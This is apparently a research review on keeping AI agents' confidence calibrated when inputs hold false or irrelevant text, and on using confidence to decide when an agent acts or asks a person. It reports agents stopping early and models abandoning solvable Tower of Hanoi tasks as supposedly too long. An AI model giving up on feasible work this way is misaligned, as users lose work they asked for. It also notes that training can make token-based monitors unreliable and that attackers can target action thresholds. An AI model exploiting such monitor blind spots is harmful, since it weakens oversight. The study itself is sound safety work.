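Some agents stop too early when they still have time left. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents chose to end 124 runs. In some, they had done most of the work and stopped just short of a passing solution. Kimi K2.6 stopped much earlier, with an average score of 0.11 when it quit.

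### Giving up on solvable problems

An agent can also fail because it underestimates what it can do. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied models that abandon a problem because they expect to run out of tokens. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 12 disks need 4,095 moves, which fits within the models' output limits. A panel of language models checked each response for statements that the task was too long to complete.

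| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up this way |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

When a response expressed this worry, the model overestimated its token use by about 24%. Otherwise, it underestimated it by 19%. Accuracy was 15 points lower when the worry appeared, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers were also 54% longer than incorrect ones. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up because they overestimate the work involved. But they asked for the token estimate after the model had answered, so a model that had just called the task too long may have given a figure to match.

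Coding agents make the opposite error. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), agents systematically underestimated, before starting a task, how many tokens they would read and write. An agent that does this can run out of budget on a task it expected to finish. Asking models for the same estimate before the Tower of Hanoi would show whether a high estimate predicts that a model will give up.

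## Which methods keep confidence calibrated under load?

Several methods lower calibration error, but researchers have mostly tested them on the same kind of question they were fitted to. The best evidence that these gains carry over to new conditions comes from NOVA, which trains models on noisy passages and also improved their calibration on real search results. Even there, the average ECE was still about 0.30.

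### Why a correction fitted on clean questions can fail

The standard correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for neural networks. A model computes a score $z_i$ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number $T$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

Researchers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of questions with known answers. A value above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident. With two options, the method divides the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by $T$.

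Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to every answer on clean two-option questions and gets 80% right. A temperature of 2.12 lowers its confidence to 80%, so calibration is perfect. If adding false passages reduces accuracy to 50% and the model still gives 95% confidence, the same temperature leaves its confidence at 80%, which is 30 points too high. On easy questions with 96% accuracy, that temperature would leave the model 16 points underconfident.

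Any fixed correction that takes only the confidence as input cannot adjust for a drop in accuracy that leaves confidence unchanged. In the NOVA experiment, false passages lowered accuracy while mean confidence barely changed, so a corrected confidence would have barely changed either.

Temperature scaling also can't lower a high confidence below 50%, because dividing the log-odds moves a confidence toward 50% but never past it. Very hard tasks can call for much lower confidences, such as 10%. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, applied temperature scaling to agents answering Humanity's Last Exam, where most attempts fail. It lowered the ECE of the agents' final-step token confidence from 0.69 to only 0.44.

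### Undoing the shift from irrelevant text

Added text can also push a model toward one answer, and no temperature can reverse that. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, gave four small multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, yes-or-no questions about pictures. They asked each question with and without an unrelated sentence, and measured the margin between the two answers:

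$$m = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

The margin with the sentence, $m_c$, was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it, $m_0$:

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

For LLaVA-1.5 7B on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in the picture, $a$ was 0.55 and $b$ was −1.05, and the line explained 90% of the variation. A margin of 1, or a 73% chance of "yes", became −0.49, or 38%. This changed the model's answer to "no", and temperature scaling can't change it back, because dividing the margin by a positive temperature leaves it negative. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sentence takes attention away from the picture, which shrinks the margin, and adds a bias of its own, which shifts the margin.

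Affine correction reverses both effects by computing $(m_c - b)/a$. Fitting it requires pairs of prompts with and without the added text, but doesn't require knowing the correct answers. On new POPE questions, the added sentence cut LLaVA's accuracy from 86.1% to 78.0%, and the correction raised it to 84.6%. The values of $a$ and $b$ fitted on POPE also raised accuracy by 2 to 8 points on three other question sets with the same kind of added sentence.

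The values above come from sentences placed after the question, and a correction based on them would increase the error when the sentence comes first. In that position, $a$ was 0.73 and $b$ was only −0.04. A question with a 27% chance of "yes" would have 32% with the sentence in front, and the correction would raise that to 62%. With irrelevant passages from a search system, $b$ ranged from −0.07 to 0.31 across the four models, so a correction for a strong pull toward "no" would be wrong there too.

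The method also requires knowing that the added text is irrelevant, because if the text contained real evidence, the correction would remove part of that evidence's effect. Wang and colleagues tested the correction only on LLaVA, and measured accuracy and how often answers changed rather than ECE.

### CaliDist

Affine correction applies the same adjustment to every question. *CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) instead tests how easily distractors change a model's answer to each question. It found that accuracy was often above 80% or 90% on questions where the answer rarely changed, and fell sharply as changes became more common.

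The method first prompts the model with the question without a distractor and records the answer $\hat{y}$ and its confidence $p$. It then repeats the question once for each option the model rejected, adding a distractor that favors that option. The distractor can be an assertion ("Wikipedia claims that the answer is ..."), a question ("Do you think the answer could be ...?") or a false statement inserted into the question. Templates produce all three types automatically.

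Each of the $k$ distractors yields an answer $\tilde{y}_j$ with confidence $p'_j$. The first measure is the instability of the answer, in which each change counts in proportion to the confidence of the new answer:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{\tilde{y}_j \neq \hat{y}\}\,p'_j$$

The second is the shift in confidence:

$$\delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}p'_j\,\Bigr|$$

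A raw reliability score combines them:

$$\lambda_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, $10^{-10}$, that prevents division by zero. The method rescales this score to a value $\lambda$ between 0 and 10, using the lowest and highest scores on 200 questions with known answers. The final confidence is

$$\frac{p}{1+e^{-\beta(\lambda-\alpha)}}$$

The same 200 questions determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which are the values that give the lowest Brier score.

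Suppose a model answers a five-option question with 95% confidence. Two of the four distractors change its answer, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8. The other two don't, and the confidences are 0.9 and 0.6. Then

$$\mu = \frac{0.7+0.8}{4} = 0.375, \qquad \delta = |0.95-0.75| = 0.20, \qquad \lambda_{\text{raw}} = \frac{0.625}{0.20} = 3.125$$

If the scores on the 200 questions ran from 0 to 12.5, $\lambda$ is 2.5. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the method multiplies the original confidence by 0.62, which gives 59%.

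Jawad and Caragea report that ECE fell from 23% to 7% on average, in tests with seven classification benchmarks and six models. The gain depended heavily on the signal. These are the average ECEs with assertions as distractors:

| Model | Token-level: before | After | Stated: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
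| Phi-4-mini | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Stated confidence on the two commercial models didn't improve, which limits the method's use on closed models.

Some of CaliDist's gain comes from having 200 questions with known answers rather than from the distractors. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's ECE was 0.028 with CaliDist and 0.033 with isotonic regression, a standard correction fitted to the same number of questions. AUROC gives better evidence that the distractors help, because applying the same increasing curve to every confidence score can't change how the answers rank. Qwen3's AUROC rose by 4 to 10 points on the four benchmarks that Jawad and Caragea checked.

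### When the answer changes but the confidence doesn't

The formula for reliability has a serious flaw. Suppose all four distractors change the model's answer, and it gives each new answer 95% confidence, exactly as it gave the first. Instability is 0.95, the highest it can be at that confidence. But the shift in confidence is zero, so the raw reliability is

$$\frac{1-0.95}{0+10^{-10}} = 500{,}000{,}000$$

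The method caps this at 10, the best possible score, and leaves the confidence at 95%. If the new answers had 90% confidence instead, the raw score would be 2 and the final confidence would be 38%.

Jawad and Caragea most want to penalize a model that abandons every answer but stays equally sure, a behavior they compare to the Dunning-Kruger effect. Their own example works only because confidence moves by 5 points, which keeps the denominator from being zero. Feeding the two measures separately into a logistic regression would avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

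A zero shift among the 200 fitting questions can also put the top of the scale in the billions. Almost every other question then gets a $\lambda$ near 0, and the method multiplies almost every confidence by the same number. This is especially likely with stated confidence because models tend to repeat round numbers. That may be why Qwen3's stated confidence on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, had the same ECE and Brier score to four decimals with all three kinds of distractor.

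CaliDist also can't correct underconfidence, because its multiplier is always below 1 and can only lower confidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated confidence on HellaSwag had an ECE of 0.226 before and after CaliDist was applied. The model's token-level results imply that it got about 90% of the answers right. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, so if accuracy was similar when the model stated its confidence, overconfidence added at most about 0.10 and at least half of the error was underconfidence.

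Values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted on MNLI or on commonsense questions still helped on scientific sentences and algebra problems. But Jawad and Caragea didn't test prompts that already contained a false passage, so it isn't known whether the method would flag an answer that came from one.

### DINCO

DINCO, the method in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, also presents a model with rival answers, but it asks about each one separately and needs no fitting. It addresses a weakness that the researchers call suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. He can't have been born in both years, so the two confidences should add up to no more than 100%.

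To check whether lack of knowledge makes this worse, the researchers had Qwen3 8B rate its confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. If the model's confidence were low whenever it lacked the answer, the ten ratings would sum to about 1 on questions it got right and about 0 on the others. Instead, the mean and median sums were both higher on the questions it got wrong.

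DINCO therefore divides the confidence in the main answer by the total:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(c_0)+\sum_{c} f(c)\,w_{\text{unique}}(c)\,w_{\text{contra}}(c)\bigr)}$$

Here $f$ is the model's confidence in a claim, $c_0$ is the main answer, and the sum runs over alternatives the model generated. A small second model sets the weights. The weight $w_{\text{unique}}$ makes alternatives that repeat one another count less, and $w_{\text{contra}}$ does the same for those that don't contradict the main answer. The final confidence is the average of this value and the agreement between samples.

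Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to its answer and 80% and 60% to two genuine rivals. The normalized confidence is 0.9/2.3, or 39%. If 80% of the model's samples agree with that answer, the final confidence is about 60%.

The researchers allowed DINCO and plain sampling about ten model calls each:

| Model and questions | ECE: P(True) | ECE: agreement | ECE: DINCO | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: DINCO |
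|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

DINCO used 32% more computation than drawing ten samples, but even 100 samples from Qwen3 8B didn't perform as well. SimpleQA was written to be hard for frontier models, so the last two rows suggest DINCO works on hard questions. DINCO also lowered Qwen3 8B's ECE on individual claims in longer biographies from 0.43 to 0.08.

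Token probabilities account for part of the gain. With text alone, GPT-4.1's ECE rose to 0.16 and its AUROC fell to 0.61, below the AUROC of 0.75 for agreement between samples.

The formula also assumes that only one candidate can be right. On the *Frozen* question, normalization will cut a justified 95% for "Elsa" to 50% unless the second model recognizes that "Anna" doesn't conflict with it. If a model relies on a false passage, it will give the passage's answer high confidence and the rivals low confidence, so the total will be close to 1 and normalization will barely lower the unjustified confidence. The main experiments didn't cover either case.

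### Presenting the answer as the user's

A simpler method, from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be correct. This changes only who appears to have given the answer, which matters because models are more confident in their own answers. In tests with six open-weight models and three benchmarks, it improved calibration by up to 26%. It requires one extra model call, but no retraining or known correct answers.

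This method doesn't need refitting when the load changes, but it removes only the overconfidence that comes from a model judging its own work. That may be a small part of the total on hard tasks. When Kaddour and colleagues had a second instance of a model judge finished coding work, its forecasts were still 34 to 55 points above the success rate.

### NOVA: training on noisy passages

Training can teach a model to respond to the load itself. After finding that false and irrelevant passages made small models overconfident, Liu and colleagues wrote three rules for what a model should do with retrieved text:

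1. If passages contradict each other, give the answer and the confidence it would have given without them.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, answer as if they weren't there.
3. If no passage helps, rely on its own knowledge.

Liu and colleagues then had each model answer training questions from HotpotQA with three passages in various mixtures. The model judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the three together pointed to one answer, then gave its own answer and confidence. It produced several responses per question. They kept the responses that followed the rules and made correct judgments, and from these chose the ones whose confidence was closest to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. About 2,000 examples remained, and they trained each model on its own responses.

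The table compares ECE with an ordinary prompt, with the three rules written into the prompt, and after training. The last two columns use passages from a real search system:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rules in prompt | NOVA | Real search: ordinary prompt | Real search: NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
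| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Training lowered ECE by 10.9 points on average. The rules in the prompt lowered it by about half as much without any training, but they also lowered AUROC for three of the four models, while NOVA raised AUROC for all four. Training on the answers and confidences without the judgments about passages left average ECE unchanged at 0.41. The models seem to have needed practice in assessing the passages as well as examples of good confidences.

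The test on real search results is the strongest, because the models were trained on artificial passages and three of the four question sets were new to them. Average ECE still fell from 0.49 to 0.30. In another test, with five passages instead of three, ECE fell by 8 points.

An ECE of 0.30 is still poor. The first rule can also make a model ignore correct information, because one false passage is enough to create a contradiction, and a model that then falls back on memory ignores the correct passage too. This would hurt accuracy on recent events, which the model can know about only from the passages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may lower confidence without correcting the answer. They tested short answers and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the training helps with long inputs or larger models.

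### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can train confidence without hand-written rules. The model attempts a task, states a confidence $c$ and receives a reward based on the Brier score:

$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The model earns the highest average reward when its reported confidence $c$ equals its true chance of success $p$. With a 70% chance of success, reporting 70% earns 0.79 on average and reporting 90% earns 0.75. A reward for success alone would be the same whatever confidence the model reported.

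RLCR, a 2025 method from Damani and colleagues, uses a Brier reward to train confidence on questions with a single answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends the method to agents by scoring the confidence at every step against the outcome of the whole task. Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 2,880 attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, over 120 rounds of four tasks with six attempts at each. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

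Discrimination improved modestly. In the first three steps, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10 with the four versions of the reward, compared with 0.02 for an agent trained only to report confidence in the right format.

None of these versions was a pure Brier reward. One added a bonus of $0.4\,c(1-c)$ to keep confidences away from 0% and 100%. With this bonus, the best report is no longer $p$ but

$$c = \frac{p+0.2}{1.4}$$

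so an agent with a 90% chance of success earns most by reporting 79%. The bonus itself builds in some miscalibration.

In another experiment, training on recorded runs produced larger gains. On WebShop, the simulated shop, AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85. But step count and output length alone predicted success there with an AUROC of 0.80, and on ALFWorld and the text game TextWorld they predicted it better than the trained confidence did.

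Training also made the entropy of the model's token predictions an unreliable signal of success. Before training, this entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did. Afterward, its AUROC was 0.43 on WebShop and 0.40 on TextWorld, both below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the model tended to predict tokens with more certainty on runs that failed. Developers who train stated confidence should therefore recheck any monitor that uses token probabilities.

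In the experiment with recorded runs, the model was trained separately for each environment, so the gains don't show that the skill carries over to other environments. A Brier reward trains a model to match its confidence to outcomes on the training tasks. If those tasks contain no false passages, the reward doesn't train the model to lower its confidence when an input contains one.

### Predictors fitted to trajectories

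A separate predictor can estimate an agent's chance of success without changing the agent. Zhang and colleagues compute 48 features from the token probabilities in a trajectory. The features describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, how it behaves at the start and end, and how long the run is. A logistic regression fitted to runs with known outcomes turns these features into a probability of success. The version that performed best also drops features that contribute little. The predictor makes no extra model calls, and when trained on 100 to 400 graded runs, it beat larger neural networks on one set of factual questions. But it needs token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

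Zhang and colleagues also fitted the predictor on one set of tasks and applied it unchanged to another:

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if fitted on the target | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
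| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the predictor fitted to MMLU-Pro ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one fitted to that exam, but its probabilities were far too high. The signs of a doubtful run carried over, but the predictor's probabilities still reflected the success rate on a much easier test. Refitting only $b$ on some graded runs from the new task might correct most of the error, because changing $b$ raises or lowers every probability without changing the ranking. With 100 runs and a success rate of 10%, the standard error of the estimated rate would be only about 3 percentage points.

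Fitting the predictor on more varied tasks also improves calibration. A predictor trained on seven question sets had an ECE of 0.12 on GAIA, a test of general assistants that was not in its training data, compared with 0.14 for one fitted to GAIA. The predictor fitted to GAIA still ranked runs slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.69 against 0.65.

### Choosing between them

The methods differ most in what they require and in how far from their original conditions researchers have tested them:

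| Method | Extra calls per answer | Data needed in advance | Hardest test of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine correction | None | Prompts with and without the added text | Other question sets, same kind of text |
| CaliDist | One or two per rejected option | 200 questions with known answers per task | Other classification tasks with clean prompts |
| DINCO | About nine | None | Hard factual questions and biographies |
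| Answer presented as the user's | One | None | Three benchmarks, with nothing to fit |
| NOVA | None | About 2,000 training examples | Real search results |
| Brier reward | None | Outcomes of about 2,900 attempts | Separate training for each recorded environment |
| Trajectory predictor | None | Hundreds of graded runs | Unseen tasks for general assistants |

DINCO is the easiest to try on a model that exposes token probabilities, since it needs no known answers. For a system that reads search results, there is better evidence for NOVA, but it requires training the model, which only the provider or the owner of an open-weight model can do. The two could also work together, because DINCO can normalize the confidence of a model that NOVA has trained to discount bad passages.

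None of these studies compares the methods on the same questions under several loads. A fair comparison would fit each method on clean questions, freeze it, and then test it on versions of those questions with false passages added, with neutral filler added, or reworded to be ambiguous. Mean confidence and accuracy on each version would show which methods lower confidence when accuracy falls and which have only learned the average accuracy on the clean questions.

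## What would safe deployment of agents require of calibration?

An unsupervised agent needs its confidence to stay close to its success rate in all the conditions it is likely to meet. It also needs to report that confidence before any step it can't undo. Researchers have yet to show that any agent meets this standard, and developers rarely publish figures showing how far their models are from it.

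### Load-robust calibration, formally

Let $\hat{P}$ be the agent's confidence, let $Y$ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $\ell$ be a load condition, such as "two false passages" or "100,000 tokens of irrelevant text". The agent's calibration is load-robust with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if

$$\bigl|P(Y=1 \mid \hat{P}=q,\ \text{load}=\ell) - q\bigr| \le \varepsilon$$

for every confidence $q$ that the agent reports and every condition $\ell$ on a stated list. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, tasks with 90% confidence have to succeed between 85% and 95% of the time in each condition. The definition promises nothing about a load that isn't on the list.

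Average calibration is a much weaker requirement, because opposite errors cancel out. Suppose an agent reports 80% confidence on every task, succeeds on 95% of clean tasks and 65% of loaded ones, and gets equal numbers of each. On average it is perfectly calibrated. But if it is allowed to act whenever its confidence is above 75%, it will act on every loaded task and fail 35% of them. Under the definition above, this agent's tolerance is no better than 0.15.

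### When to act and when to ask

The right threshold for acting depends on what mistakes and questions cost. Suppose a wrong action costs $L$, asking a person to take over costs $c$, and the person always gets the task right. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, acting costs $(1-p)L$ on average. Acting is cheaper than asking when

$$(1-p)L < c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

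If a wrong action costs \$100 and asking a person costs \$25, the agent should act without asking when it is more than 75% confident. If a wrong action costs \$1,000 and asking costs \$50, the threshold is 95%. Asking is less useful when the person also makes mistakes. If the person gets a share $e$ of the tasks wrong, the threshold falls to $1 - e - c/L$, where $c$ is the cost of asking and $L$ is the cost of a wrong action. In the second example, an error rate of 5% lowers the threshold from 95% to 90%.

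Hu and colleagues propose that the model's provider should make sure its confidence matches observed outcomes, and that the developer who deploys the model should choose the confidence threshold based on the costs of errors, abstentions and human review.

The next table applies the \$100 and \$25 costs to 100 clean and 100 loaded tasks. All three agents succeed on 95% of clean tasks and 65% of loaded ones, and all are calibrated on average.

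| Confidence the agent reports | Tasks it acts on | Expected failures | Tasks it hands over | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on everything | 200 | 40 | 0 | \$4,000 |
| 95% on clean tasks, 65% on loaded ones | 100 | 5 | 100 | \$3,000 |
| 95% on clean tasks and half the loaded ones, 35% on the other half | 150 | 7.5 | 50 | \$2,000 |

The agents in the last two rows both satisfy the formal definition with zero tolerance if the success rates match the confidences in each half, but they differ in discrimination. Among loaded tasks, the agent that always reports 65% has an AUROC of 0.5, and the agent that reports 95% or 35% has an AUROC of 0.83. The second agent's better ranking halves the number of tasks a person has to do.

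A person can also help without taking over the task. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that users often leave out information or don't specify the exact task, and that an agent should then ask a question instead of only reporting its uncertainty as a number. Suppose an error costs \$1,000 and a \$10 question raises the chance of success from 70% to 97%. Asking and then acting costs \$40 on average, less than the \$50 for handing the task over.

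An agent has to identify the source of its uncertainty to choose between asking the user and looking something up. Splitting an uncertainty score into aleatoric and epistemic parts may not identify that source. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two parts had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they carried nearly the same information.

### How overconfidence moves the threshold

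If an agent overestimates its chance of success by $\delta$, requiring confidence of at least $t$ before it acts only ensures a chance of success of at least $t-\delta$. With a 95% threshold and 10 points of overconfidence, the agent acts on tasks it has only an 85% chance of completing. If a wrong action costs \$1,000, acting on such a task costs \$150 on average, three times the \$50 cost of asking.

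A developer can raise the threshold to compensate, but only up to 100%. If confidence may be too high by as much as $\varepsilon$, the safe threshold is $1 - c/L + \varepsilon$. This is at most 100% only if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{c}{L}$$

The tolerance therefore has to shrink as the stakes rise. If asking a question costs \$50, the tolerance can be 5 percentage points when an error costs \$1,000, but only 0.005 points when an error costs \$1 million. That level of reliability would be hard to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than 0.005% of the time, a tester would need about 60,000 runs without a failure in each load condition.

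### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many groups of tasks at once, not just on average. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model whose underconfidence about US state capitals offsets its overconfidence about citations for mathematical theorems.

The groups can overlap, which suits agents, because one task can have a long input, a false passage and a missing detail. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) measures the error in each group by squaring the gap at each confidence value and weighting it by how often that value occurs. In symbols, a predictor $f$ is approximately multicalibrated if, for every group $g$,

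$$\sum_{q} P\bigl(f(x)=q \mid x \in g\bigr)\,\bigl(P(Y=1 \mid f(x)=q,\ x\in g) - q\bigr)^2 \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. A standard way to achieve this is to search for a group and a confidence value with a large gap, shift those confidences to match the observed success rate, and repeat until no large gap is left. For the agent that always reports 80%, with clean and loaded tasks as the groups, the procedure would change its confidence to 95% on clean tasks and 65% on loaded ones.

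Multicalibration is slightly weaker than load-robust calibration because it weights the error at each confidence level by the share of tasks at that level. Suppose 1% of the tasks in a group get 99% confidence but only half of them succeed. This adds $0.01 \times 0.49^2 \approx 0.002$ to the group's error, so the predictor could pass with a small $\alpha$. But an agent with a cautious confidence threshold would act on exactly those tasks.

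A more serious limit is that the system must detect which groups a task belongs to. It can count tokens and lower its confidence on long inputs, but it has no similar way to detect that a passage is false. A developer could calibrate the system perfectly on tasks labeled "contains a false passage" and still be unable to use the result, because real tasks arrive without the label. The developer would have to define the group by something the system can detect, such as whether two passages disagree.

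Finer groups give stronger guarantees. If every possible input formed its own group, only a predictor that gave the true probability for each input would be multicalibrated. But each group needs enough tasks with known outcomes, and there is far too little data for groups that fine. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024) describes a related method that needs only a few examples per group to predict how accurate a model will be above each confidence threshold, which is close to what a developer needs to know to choose a threshold.

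### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores that may be badly calibrated into a rule with a guaranteed error rate. Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* to remove useless text from search results before a model reads them. They gave each snippet a score, with lower scores for more relevant text, and collected the scores of $n$ snippets already labeled relevant. The cutoff was the score at position

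$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the $n$ scores run from smallest to largest. A new relevant snippet then has at least a $1-\alpha$ chance of falling within the cutoff.

The rule kept at least the target share of relevant snippets on both collections. With a 95% target and GPT-4o's relevance ratings as the scores, it removed 46.5% of the retrieved text on one collection and slightly improved the answers. Keeping the 30 top-ranked snippets instead retained only 76% of the relevant ones. A language model supplied the relevance labels, so the guarantee covers the snippets that model would label relevant.

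The same recipe could decide when an agent may act, although Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test this. One takes $n$ past tasks on which the agent failed, sorts them by the confidence it reported beforehand, and sets the threshold at the same position in the list. If the agent acts only above this threshold, then

$$P(\text{agent acts} \mid \text{it would fail}) \le \alpha$$

With 99 past failures and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest confidence among those failures, and on average the agent will act on at most 5% of the tasks it would fail.

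This works even if the confidences are uncalibrated, as long as they discriminate between successes and failures. For the agent that always reports 80%, the threshold would be 80%, so the agent would never act. The guarantee limits the share of failures that get through, not their number. With 1,000 tasks and a 5% failure rate, two or three failures would get through. If the failure rate rose to 35%, 17 or 18 would.

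Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the cases used to set the threshold. A new load breaks this assumption. Suppose all 99 past failures came from clean tasks that were plainly difficult, so the agent had low confidence in most of them. False passages can make the agent fail with high confidence, and the share of failures above the threshold can then exceed 5%. A hostile load is worse because an attacker can search for inputs that produce failures above the threshold.

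Multicalibration has the same weakness, since it assumes that future tasks in each group resemble past ones. A developer can set a separate conformal threshold for each known load, so that good results on easy cases don't hide poor results on hard ones. For unknown loads, Chakraborty and colleagues propose updating the thresholds as topics change, but they leave this to future work.

### A warning has to come in time

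A drop in an agent's confidence can prevent damage only if it comes before the harmful action. On long web searches, agents' confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. If an agent sends a payment halfway through a task, only its confidence up to that point can help decide whether to stop the payment.

Testers should mark the irreversible steps in each task, such as sending a message, deleting a file or placing an order, and score the last confidence the agent reported before each one. They should also ask the agent about the decision it is about to make. Before a payment, "Is this the right account to pay?" is a better question than "Will the whole task succeed?", because an agent can pay the right account and fail later, or recover from a bad search but not from a bad payment.

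### A test protocol

A test of load-robust calibration should start from matched tasks, each with a clean version and loaded versions that differ only in what the tester added. The agent should attempt each version many times, because a load can greatly change the results on a few tasks. In the accuracy tests by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the change that filler caused.

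When the difficulty comes from ambiguity, the right action changes as well. Hu and colleagues suggest pairing answerable cases with underspecified ones and recording both the model's confidence and whether it answers, asks or abstains. They apply this to premature closure, in which a model settles on a medical diagnosis without enough evidence. Recording both makes it possible to distinguish overconfidence from a tendency to answer despite low confidence, which needs a different remedy.

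Testers should increase load in steps, for example zero, one, two and four false passages, or 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of irrelevant text. They should first vary one kind of load at a time to see which does harm, then combine them, since agents face several at once. Each condition needs its own mean confidence, success rate and AUROC, and enough tasks to measure them. To measure a success rate of 65% to within 5 points, a tester needs about 350 independent tasks at a given confidence, and to within 2 points, about 2,200.

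The headline result should be calibration in the worst condition rather than the average, but chance alone makes the worst of many conditions look bad. If an agent is perfectly calibrated at 80% and a tester runs 100 tasks in each of 20 conditions, the worst condition will typically show about 7 points of overconfidence. The tester can correct for this by using half of the tasks to identify the worst condition and the other half to measure its calibration gap. Zhang and colleagues used a similar split to check their figures for the worst-hit questions.

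Developers should reserve some kinds of load for testing. For example, a developer might fit a correction on long inputs and irrelevant text, then test it on false passages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this kind of test for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in one set came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. In another test, attackers got a fixed number of attempts, and the model passed only if it withstood all of them. A calibration test could use the same design and count an attack as successful if it produces a wrong action with confidence above the threshold.

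### What developers publish

Model developers publish almost nothing that would let a customer choose a threshold. The GPT-4 report contained calibration curves, which plot accuracy against confidence. In a November 2026 survey, Hu and colleagues found no calibration metric in 29 reports on later models from ten developers, though some reports give accuracy on factual questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked nine model families and found the same.

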